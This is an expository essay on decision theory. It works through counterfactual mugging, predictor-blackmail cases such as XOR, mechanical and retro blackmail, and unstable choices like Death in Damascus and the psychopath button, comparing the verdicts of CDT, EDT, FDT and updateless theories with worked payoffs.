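A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city if the driver predicts perfectly. In counterfactual mugging, even a perfect Predictor asks refusers for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, and they keep their money. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by Abram Demski, calls cases like the hitchhiker's "all-upside" and cases like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". In a mixed-upside case, the gains go to a possible version of the agent that she no longer believes is real, and whether the policy is good depends entirely on her earlier probabilities. Gauthier's narrower rule also separates the two cases, because paying the driver leaves the agent better off than if she had never planned to pay, and paying the Predictor does not.

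*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent case without the strange benefactor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she draws a low card, showing it would cost her nothing, while hiding it would cost her 25 cents because Bob would say 0.5. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows any card.

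Poker players face choices like this, so the structure is less exotic than it seems in Nesov's story, but they usually play many hands and have a reputation to protect. In a single game, Alice has a reason to hide a low card only if Bob can predict her policy. Even then, she will show it if she decides by what she can see.

### Reasons to pay

The most common argument for paying is that she would have bound herself to pay if she had known about the deal in time. Nesov mentions a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that agents should act as they would have precommitted to act. They point out that an agent who chooses among policies can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as CDT would, so the wider choice cannot make her do worse. This is true if her results are judged by her beliefs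 before the toss. Someone who refuses after seeing tails is using her present beliefs, and by those the wider choice has cost her $100.

A commenter on Nesov's post asks the reader to imagine that the coin lands heads and the Predictor apologises to an agent, saying it would have given her $10,000 if she had been willing to pay on tails. She would certainly wish she had been that sort of person. Since she might have faced either outcome, she should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. But the wish makes sense only while heads is still possible. An agent who finds herself paying the Predictor learns only that she is about to lose $100, whereas an agent who finds herself taking one box in Newcomb's problem gains evidence that the box contains the large prize.

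A second argument is based on how an agent would rewrite her own decision procedure if she could. A CDT agent who expected such offers would make herself someone who pays, since this would cause the Predictor to forecast payment. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that theories an agent would rewrite are not worth studying. But as Soares and Fallenstein show, a CDT agent would rewrite herself to pay only in cases that begin after the rewrite. If the Predictor has already copied her program, CDT gives her no reason to become a payer, because rewriting herself won't alter the copy. The argument is therefore a reason for designers to build agents who pay in future muggings, but not a reason for an agent who has already seen tails, and was not built to pay, to hand over the money.

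A third argument appeals to a long series of such bets. If the Predictor tossed a new coin every week, people who always paid would soon be far richer than people who refused. Nesov rules out such a series by having the Predictor make the offer only once. A series can give EDT and CDT agents ordinary reasons to pay that they lack in a single bet, as with repeated offers of the toxin.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a version in which the Predictor keeps returning to ask for another $100 on the basis of the same toss. If it came every day for fifty years, a payer would hand over $1,825,000, and would have collected $182,500,000 had the coin landed heads. By her beliefs before the toss, this is an excellent bet. Demski suggests thinking of an updateless choice as a bargain between the agent's selves in the two branches, in which the one who sees tails might agree to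 give up $100 but not to do so forever. However, as a comment on the paper points out, the payer learns nothing relevant after the first visit. Anyone who would pay on the first day and refuse on the thousandth therefore needs a reason other than new evidence. The repetition makes the cost of ignoring the toss more vivid, but it is the same kind of cost as the first $100.

### Reasons to refuse

One reason to refuse is that she never agreed to anything. Another comment on Nesov's post tries to weaken this objection with a lottery story. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Only two are left, and none of the other 98 has won. You are out when the company calls at your house, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and many people would feel they owed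 him the money even though they never asked him to buy it.

But unlike the Predictor, Bob has spent $100 and is a friend whom you will see again. He would also have given you the prize even if you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing ticket. Someone who repays Bob out of fairness or friendship can consistently refuse to pay the Predictor, just as someone can pay a human driver out of gratitude and still take both transparent boxes.

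The other reason is that the heads branch does not exist. Nesov anticipates the reply that it might be real somewhere, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs. He stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all worlds and that the agent doesn't care about the rest. An updateless agent can accept this because she doesn't need to believe the heads branch exists. She gives it a weight of one half because that was its probability before the toss. An agent who refuses to pay asks why she should keep using a probability she knows is out of date. She would not accept any answer from the three arguments for paying unless she already cared how her policy would have done on heads.

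### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and the pseudonymous writer Cousin_it independently devised a case in which refusers can't dismiss the other branch so easily. Leong's post *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the original version and a newer one. In the original, the Predictor tosses a coin, announces the result and asks the agent for $100 either way. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

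| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays is $9,900 better off than someone who never does, however the coin lands. A CDT agent still refuses, because her payment has no effect on the forecast of what she would have done on the other result, so she gets nothing. An updateless agent pays on either result. In the newer version, the Predictor asks for only $1 and does $1 million of damage to anyone it predicts would have refused on the other result. One commenter says he would refuse, because only a version of himself that doesn't exist could bring the punishment on him. Another replies that the Predictor would forecast this refusal and punish him.

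Leong thinks the case shows that it is a mistake to consider only one's own branch, which would remove the main reason for refusing in Nesov's problem. A comment on another of his posts, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, disputes this, arguing that an EDT agent can also collect the $9,900 if she thinks that what she does on heads is good evidence of what she would do on tails. With these prizes, paying is worthwhile for her if it raises the probability that she would have paid on the other result by more than one percentage point. She pays to become richer in the branch she is in, much as she cooperates with her twin, and can still refuse when only the other branch would benefit. The comment seems right. The case is a serious problem for CDT, but a person can pay in it without accepting that she should pay in Nesov's.

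### Which earlier beliefs count

Whether an updateless agent pays depends on the probability it assigned to heads before the toss. If h is that probability, paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive when h exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. An updateless agent who thought the coin was fair pays, and one who knew it would land heads only once in 200 tosses refuses. The two may agree about everything that has actually happened, including that the coin landed tails, and still act differently because their earlier probabilities differed.

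It is also unclear how far back those beliefs should go. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the Predictor. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of the Predictor. Paying has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only when p is below about 0.33. The threshold is 9/29, or about 0.31, in a reply that has the agent pay $1,000 instead of $100. If the two beings are equally likely, the agent should refuse.

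An updateless agent who dismisses No-mega because she has met the Predictor, and has no reason to think No-mega exists, needs a principle for deciding which observations to ignore. She learned about the Predictor by observation, just as she learned that the coin landed tails, yet she uses the first fact and ignores the second. She could instead choose as if she had not yet heard of either being, but then her choice would depend on how likely she thought each was to exist, and few people have settled views about that.

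Demski raises a more general form of this worry. A very broad range of hypotheses will include some strange ones, such as a world whose ruling lizards reward agents elsewhere for updating. An agent who updates can stop caring about such a world once she learns that she doesn't live in it, but an updateless agent keeps giving it its original weight. When a commenter objected that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour, Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that all such rewards would cancel out. *Embedded Agency* adds that an earlier self can choose a policy for every situation only if she can foresee them all, and real agents keep thinking of new possibilities.

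### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The Predictor can replace the coin with a mathematical fact. It tells her that the 10,000th digit of pi is even and asks for $100. It adds that if the digit had been odd, it would have paid her $10,000, provided it had forecast that she would pay on hearing "even". If she had no idea what the digit was beforehand, she would have given even and odd a probability of one half each, so the policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950, as with the coin.

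*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* responds to the objection that the coin could have landed heads, while the digit could not have been odd. It argues that in a deterministic universe the coin could not have landed heads either. The cases still differ in what the agent lacked. What she knew about the coin was consistent with two possible worlds, and she lacked the information to tell which was hers, whereas for the digit she lacked the computing power to find the only consistent possibility.

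No moment therefore clearly counts as "before the toss". According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent that can't compute the result should agree to pay. An agent that had always known the digit would see the offer as a plain request for $100. Most agents fall between these two cases. Demski considers a bet on whether some large number is prime, where a few quick tests would shift the odds. He finds no natural way to decide how many of those tests an agent should take into account before fixing its policy.

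Holding on to the original ignorance also has odd results. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a forum post, asks whether an agent must keep paying even once the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. According to the post, this is hard to avoid if the agent is willing to bet on unknown digits and never wants to depart from a policy it once thought best. The agent would then be making sacrifices for the sake of worlds it can prove impossible.

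The forecast is also hard to define. If the digit is odd, the Predictor has to work out what the agent would do after verifying that it is even, but no correct verification could give that result. Leong proposes treating the agent as a program and asking what it returns when given the input "the digit is even", whether or not the input is true. This gives the Predictor something definite to forecast, though an agent that checks the digit itself may conclude that the input is false.

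Whether paying is a good policy also depends heavily on how the Predictor chose this fact. If it picked a digit at random, payers would win about as often as they lost, and the case would closely resemble the coin version. If it searched for a false statement and attached the prize to that, a policy of paying would lose $100 every time. Comments on both Demski's post and *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* make versions of this point. It makes the problem somewhat less puzzling, because an agent can estimate how the Predictor selects its questions without pretending to have forgotten any mathematics. But it doesn't help if the same digit was always going to decide the bet and the agent simply hadn't computed it.

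### The possibility of being a simulation

A CDT agent might be able to pay without ignoring anything she has seen. To forecast her response, the Predictor might simulate her being asked for the money, and she may be unable to tell whether she is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, and study when it works. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent's choice causes the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, the expected value of one-boxing under CDT is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing.

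Suppose that in Nesov's case the Predictor runs one simulation of the agent if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. An agent who is told that the coin landed tails can then assign equal probability to being real and to being a simulation in a world where it landed heads. Paying costs her $100 if she is real and causes her original to receive $10,000 if she is a simulation. The expected value of paying is therefore $4,950, the same as before the toss, provided that she cares about her original's money as much as her own.

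Changing the number of simulations can overturn this result. Suppose the Predictor asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads. A policy of paying now loses 50 cents on average. But if the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or either of the simulations, she has a two in three chance of being simulated. Paying then appears to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

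This calculation credits each simulation with the whole prize. If the Predictor follows one of the two at random, each controls only half the chance of winning. Paying is then worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, a loss of about 33 cents, and CDT correctly recommends refusing. If the Predictor instead requires both simulations to pay, her payment is worth $33 if she is sure the other will pay, because it then determines whether she can win, but loses about $34 on average if she is sure the other will refuse. CDT therefore permits either choice, provided she expects her copies to make the same one.

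This agrees with the general result. When all the dependence comes from exact copies, and an agent divides her credence among them in proportion to how many she expects there to be, CDT always permits the policy that was best beforehand, though it may permit others too. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to many cases without exact copies, provided that the behaviour of whatever depends on the agent varies smoothly with her policy. Where that behaviour can change abruptly, they show that in some cases no reasonable set of beliefs about which copy she is will always make CDT permit the best policy.

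The argument also changes Nesov's problem, because his agent knows that the coin landed tails and an agent who may be a simulation does not. If the Predictor used a psychological theory instead of simulations, the agent could again be certain of tails, and she should again refuse according to CDT. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the forecast even then, since it will match what she does. A causal theorist has little reason to accept this, because the forecast has no experiences and the agent can therefore rule out being it.

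## Blackmail by a predictor

An agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging keeps $100, but refusing in a blackmail case can ruin the agent. Soares and Fallenstein devised three such cases, in which a blackmailer uses a forecast of the agent's response to extort money. In all three, an agent disposed to refuse does better on average than one disposed to pay. Only EDT agents pay in the first case, while both EDT and CDT agents pay in the second. In the third, a CDT agent pays even if it has the chance to rewrite itself beforehand.

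### A letter about termites

The first case is XOR blackmail, named after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest Predictor finds out whether it is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if she has no termites and will pay, or if she has termites and will not pay. Otherwise it sends nothing. The letter explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. We assume for now that the Predictor is never wrong.

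| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Let p be the chance of termites. A payer expects to lose p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and a refuser expects to lose p × $1,000,000. Payers therefore lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average, and paying doesn't save any houses. If p is 1%, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. The table leaves out a benefit to refusers, who get a free and reliable warning about termites from the letter, as Yudkowsky points out in *termite dilemma*, a short encyclopaedia entry. Yudkowsky also objects to calling the case blackmail, since the Predictor did not put the termites there and threatens nothing.

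An EDT agent who has the letter pays. Given the letter, she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. The Predictor need not be perfect for her to pay. If it is 99% accurate and p is 1%, her chance of termites is about 0.01% given that she pays and 50% given that she refuses. With the same p, she pays whenever the accuracy is above about 51.3%.

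In the original version, the agent is an AI that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The letter asks for $100 million. Before the letter arrives, the agent's expected loss from the scandal is $600,000, but if the agent would pay, its total expected loss is $100.2 million.

A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether she has termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but she considers how her policy affects when the letter arrives. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Soares lists four combinations of letter and termites. Because the Predictor is accurate, only two of them can occur under any given policy. An agent who would pay gets the letter only when her house is sound, and one who would refuse gets it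 only when her house is infested. A policy of paying therefore costs her $1,000 whenever the letter arrives and does not make termites any less likely.

The two theories differ on what would have happened if someone with termites who refused to pay had paid instead. Under CDT, she would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000, so an infallible Predictor would have made a mistake. Under FDT, she would not have received the letter and would have lost $1,000,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives $1,001,000 for the FDT agent too, which seems to be a slip. The verdict is the same with either figure, because refusing is cheaper without termites and costs no more with them.

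### Can EDT resist the letter?

Soares and Levinstein prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence, which relies on the agent knowing her own desires, doesn't help with the letter. The Predictor's guarantee that the letter is true connects paying to the state of the house, whatever the agent's motives are.

Requiring a rational act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure she will choose it, doesn't help either. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that she will pay. Refusing would still mean termites, so she still prefers to pay. EDT refuses only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, since it then cannot evaluate paying. Borrowing a complaint from Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT is not much of a theory of choice if its agents do well only when someone has already worked out the best act and convinced them that they will choose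 it.

Both remedies fail because the forecast cannot differ from the act. Suppose instead that the Predictor bases its forecast on the agent's settled character, which she also knows, and that people occasionally act out of character. If she knows the Predictor expected her to pay, she can already infer from the letter that the house is sound, and refusing would not change that. If she knows it expected her to refuse, she can already infer that she has termites. EDT recommends refusing in both cases. The case therefore requires a Predictor who knows more about her coming choice than she does. This condition isn't demanding, since people who are still deliberating rarely know what they will decide.

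The Predictor writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones, so among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A defender of EDT might cite this difference as a reason to pay, but it reflects how the Predictor selects recipients. EDT's recommendation is different before any letter arrives, when a policy of refusing is no evidence of termites. With p at 1%, an EDT agent would then pay up to $990 to have any such letter thrown away unread. An agent using an updateless version of EDT would refuse to pay the blackmail for the same reason.

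David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Arif Ahmed replied in 2021 that EDT doesn't tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, as a truly ostrich-like theory would. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree about the pill but still think EDT mismanages the news. They cite XOR blackmail as evidence and offer another case that they consider stronger because it needs no exotic Predictor.

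In their example, John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, after which his captors erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees red. This is strong evidence of tails if he is someone who doesn't pay, but weaker evidence if he is someone who pays, because he may have rigged the light himself. Under EDT he should pay, though the dollar only makes the light less informative. Under CDT and FDT he should keep it.

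This argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. If he gives each possible sighting of a red light its own weight, his probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. But some philosophers hold that he learns only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, and under EDT he should not pay. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their argument fails on this view, which they think has peculiar consequences.

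The same question arises about the termites if the Predictor forecasts by simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that the possibility of being the simulation makes an agent's reasoning more updateless. Suppose the Predictor always simulates her reading the letter once, and p is 1%. If she learns only that some copy of her is reading it, she learns nothing about the house, because the simulation always reads it, so EDT refuses. If she instead gives more weight to worlds in which more copies read the letter, her probability of termites is about 0.5% given that she pays and about 2% given that she refuses, so EDT pays. A defender of EDT can therefore resist both cases by adopting a disputed view about self-location, but this doesn't help against a Predictor who forecasts without simulating anyone.

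### A program that only payment can stop

In mechanical blackmail, refusing to pay causes the harm. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and she has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself, and it stops only if the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer is also the Predictor. Because she does not want to incriminate herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then learns by letter that it is running.

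EDT and CDT both recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so followers of either theory receive the letter and lose $1,000. Before she makes her forecast, they would each pay up to $1,000 for a device that would force them to refuse.

An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. She reasons that if her procedure returned "refuse" on reading it, the blackmailer would probably never have started the program. If the blackmailer is never wrong, no FDT agent receives the letter. It is harder to say what the agent should do if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

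Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that she always recognises payers. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. FDT therefore refuses when e is below 0.1% and pays when it is higher. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of 0.09%, refusing costs $900, so FDT refuses. They also give 0.011% as a rate at which FDT pays, but refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which it costs $1,100.

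An FDT agent is thus much more cautious here than in the earlier cases. It pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker even if the driver is only slightly better than chance at reading faces, but it defies this blackmailer only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a thousand. If she wrongly threatened 1% of refusers, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, so the agent would pay. The threshold error rate is the demand divided by the threatened loss. In Soares and Fallenstein's original, the demand is $100 million, and the threat is a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent $150 million. An FDT agent would refuse that demand even if the blackmailer wrongly threatened almost two refusers in three.

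Refusing also helps only if the blackmailer responds to the forecast. If she would start the program regardless of what she expected the agent to do, e would be 1 and an FDT agent would pay.

### A blackmailer with the original source code

A CDT agent who expects mechanical blackmail can protect herself by committing in advance to refuse. In retro blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein order the events so that CDT advises against this commitment. The agent is again an AI, and the blackmailer is a researcher with the same virus.

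1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, who knows the whole situation, has a chance to modify itself so that it will refuse to pay.
3. The researcher uses the original code to work out whether the agent will have modified itself and whether it will pay. He releases the virus only if he is confident that it will pay.
4. If he has released the virus, the agent must pay $100 million within a day or lose $150 million.

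At step 2, a CDT agent reasons that the researcher will base his forecast on its old code, so modifying itself now cannot change the forecast. Let r be the probability that he forecasts refusal. If he does, there will be no virus and the modification will make no difference. If he forecasts payment, there will be a virus, and an agent that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The modification therefore has an expected cost of (1 − r) × $50 million and no benefit. An agent sure that the virus is coming would pay almost $50 million to avoid being modified. Soares and Fallenstein put the amount at $49 million.

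The researcher can follow this reasoning in the agent's code. He sees that the agent will leave itself unmodified and pay, so he releases the virus. If the same code had led the agent to accept the modification, he would have foreseen that too and would not have released the virus.

An earlier chance to modify itself would not help the agent if the researcher still worked from its original code. Soares and Fallenstein use this to argue that designers cannot rely on an AI built on CDT to correct the theory's faults itself.

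A CDT agent that ranks whole policies refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail, because the policy it adopts beforehand influences the forecast. It still pays in retro blackmail, because it treats the researcher's copy of its code as independent of its own choice. An FDT agent regards the copy and itself as running the same procedure, so it expects both to accept the modification or both to decline. It loses nothing if both accept, so it accepts, although it would have refused to pay even without the modification. An EDT agent also accepts at step 2, because its own acceptance is evidence that the researcher will find acceptance in the code. It pays only if it has had no chance to accept the modification before the virus arrives.

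As in counterfactual mugging, CDT's advice can change if the researcher makes his forecast by running a simulation. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one half to being that simulation. If it is the simulation, accepting prevents the virus and saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting costs at most $50 million. CDT therefore recommends accepting.

### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

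In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers functional decision theory's (FDT's) advice about blackmail insane. Suppose someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT tells him to refuse because people who refuse rarely receive such threats, but Schwarz asks how that can matter to someone who has already received one and can no longer avoid it.

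A commenter on the post replies that FDT will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. This is right. By the threshold above, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT refuses to pay $1 only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answers that his objection requires only that a blackmailer that reliable be possible, and supposing one involves no contradiction.

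Refusing then has to be defended as a policy. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in ten million. Refusing costs 10 cents on average and paying costs $1, so refusing is the better policy by 90 cents. A refuser who receives the letter gives up $999,999 by following this policy. In terms of expected utility, this is no stranger than declining insurance against a very unlikely disaster because the premium is too high. But Schwarz's victim already knows that he has received the threat, whereas someone who declines insurance doesn't yet know whether the disaster will happen.

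Another commenter argues that the victim can't take this for granted, because he might be only a hypothetical version of himself that the blackmailer is considering, and his decision helps determine whether he is real. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to judge the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and CDT generally does better by that test. He admits that he can't prove that his test is the right one, and that neither side can refute the other's verdict on the $1 from neutral premises.

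Schwarz agrees that being someone who does not give in is an advantage, but he would secure it by changing what agents want while keeping CDT. In his main example, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, which would also expose her as a blackmailer. If Donald is proud enough to prefer bringing them both down to submitting, CDT tells him to refuse. Stormy can foresee this, so she has no reason to threaten him. Concern for others can similarly lead CDT agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Schwarz's prisoners each serve one year if both keep silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. If each prisoner minds the other's years as much as her own, silence is the dominant act, because it reduces the total from ten years to two when the other is silent and leaves it at ten when the other confesses.

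This is a plausible account of why people so often resist threats and cooperate, and it doesn't require supposing anything about what a mathematical function might have returned. But as a design, it is less precise than FDT. To refuse the $1 demand, Donald would have to value defiance at more than $999,999. He would then also defy a blackmailer who threatened people at random, even though refusing would gain him nothing. Pride and concern for others can also conflict, because an agent who cares about the blackmailer has an extra reason to pay when refusing would ruin them both.

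A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that adjusting an agent's desires until it behaves well abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, leaving no way to test a decision theory. The objection is fair if the question is which act best serves the aims an agent already has. In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent cares only about her losses, and Schwarz still recommends that she pay. His proposal to adjust desires instead addresses how to build an agent that blackmailers will leave alone.

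## Death in Damascus, the psychopath button and other unstable choices

In the blackmail cases, CDT gives the agent definite advice at each step, but in other cases its advice keeps changing while she thinks. CDT evaluates an act by her current beliefs about things she can't affect, and if her leaning towards the act is evidence about those things, her beliefs change as she makes up her mind. This doesn't change CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes looks $1,000 better however sure she is of doing so. A choice is *unstable* if growing surer of either act makes the other look better.

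### An appointment with Death

Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known unstable choice in 1978, using an old tale. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if he is in the city written in the book.

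Death is a Predictor who kills the people he predicts correctly. Suppose he is never wrong, the agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Since Death is never wrong, q is also her probability that she will stay. If she is 90% sure she will stay, staying looks worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she leans towards Aleppo. Once she is 90% sure she will flee, staying looks worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so she leans back towards Damascus.

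If her swings get smaller, she settles where the two acts look equally good. That happens when (1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so q, the probability she gives to staying, is 0.5005, and each act looks worth $499,500. This point would hardly change if the Predictor were right only 99% of the time.

An EDT agent stays in Damascus. She should expect Death to be in whichever city she chooses, so staying gets her nothing and fleeing to Aleppo loses her $1,000. An FDT agent compares the same two payoffs, because Death's forecast depends on what her decision procedure returns.

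She dies under both theories, but neither has her pay for the trip to Aleppo. If CDT agents choose in the proportions of the resting point, 49.95% of them will pay, at an average cost of $499.50 across all agents. Soares and Levinstein ask why anyone would spend the money knowing that it won't help. A causal theorist can answer that everyone who died in Damascus would have lived if she had gone to Aleppo. This is true given how CDT constructs hypothetical situations, but agents who act on it still die.

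### Deliberational equilibrium

Causal theorists call such a resting point a *deliberational equilibrium*. In Brian Skyrms's theory, an agent raises her probability of performing any act that looks better than what she currently expects to get. She then adjusts her beliefs about the world to match, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) both hold that she should choose from this state, but for different reasons. Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, so the back-and-forth is only a way to find it. He treats a choice made in that state as a mixture of the two acts, in proportion to her probabilities. Joyce starts from the principle that an agent shouldn't decide while relevant information is still freely available. She can learn about where Death will be from how attractive fleeing looks to her, so she must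 keep taking this into account until it makes no further difference. At that point the acts are tied, and Joyce allows either.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) thinks CDT needs neither requirement. CDT ranks the acts by the agent's current beliefs, and each ranking is right for those beliefs. Deliberation takes time, so she may reasonably act before reaching equilibrium. An agent who recognises the problem's structure can also skip the calculation and just pick, because she knows it would end in a tie.

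The equilibrium may not be stable. If the agent is undecided and Death can foresee what will eventually settle her choice, she can be certain that she will die. Yet by CDT, a firm decision to go to Aleppo would give her about an even chance of surviving. Schwarz concludes that indecision is then worse than either act. The equilibrium exists only if she compares the two acts with each other and doesn't also evaluate remaining undecided.

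### The psychopath button

In Death in Damascus the two acts are almost equally bad, so few people mind a theory that permits either. The acts are less evenly matched in Andy Egan's cases, published in 2007. In one, Paul must decide whether to press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he would rather live among psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it would not make him one.

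Suppose not pressing is worth 0, and pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. His chance of being a psychopath is 95% if he presses and 1% if he doesn't. If c is his current probability of being one, pressing has an expected value under CDT of 10 × (1 − c) − 100 × c, or 10 − 110c, which is positive when c is below 1/11, about 9.1%.

Paul begins sure that he won't press, so c is 1%, pressing looks worth 8.9, and CDT recommends pressing. If he becomes sure that he will press, c rises to 95%, pressing looks worth −94.5, and CDT recommends not pressing. He reaches equilibrium when c is 1/11, which happens when he gives pressing a probability of about 8.6%. An EDT agent never presses, because she compares −94.5 with 0 from the start.

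Egan thought it plainly irrational to press, and concluded that CDT is false because it recommends pressing to someone with Paul's initial beliefs. Armendt replies that Egan judges this recommendation using different beliefs from those it was based on. CDT recommends pressing only while Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and recommends refraining once he expects pressing to kill him. Armendt also suspects that pressing seems irrational because people stop reasoning too early. They infer from "I would press" that "I am probably a psychopath", but don't go on to infer from "I will refrain" that "I am probably safe to press".

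The first part of this reply succeeds against Egan's wording. The second is weaker, because the case against pressing doesn't depend on what Paul believes when he finishes deliberating. Whatever beliefs lead people to press, 95% of those who do are psychopaths. If everyone pressed with the equilibrium probability of 8.6%, their average payoff would be about −8.1, while people who never pressed would average 0. A causal theorist has to treat this the way she treats the fact that two-boxers end up poorer, as a fact about who presses and not a reason against pressing.

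Arif Ahmed defends EDT but thinks Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against CDT. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if the familiar Newcomb-like problems don't refute CDT, the button doesn't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), he rejects the intuition against pressing. If it is right, he argues, then in another case an agent must prefer one option to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third, which he finds untenable.

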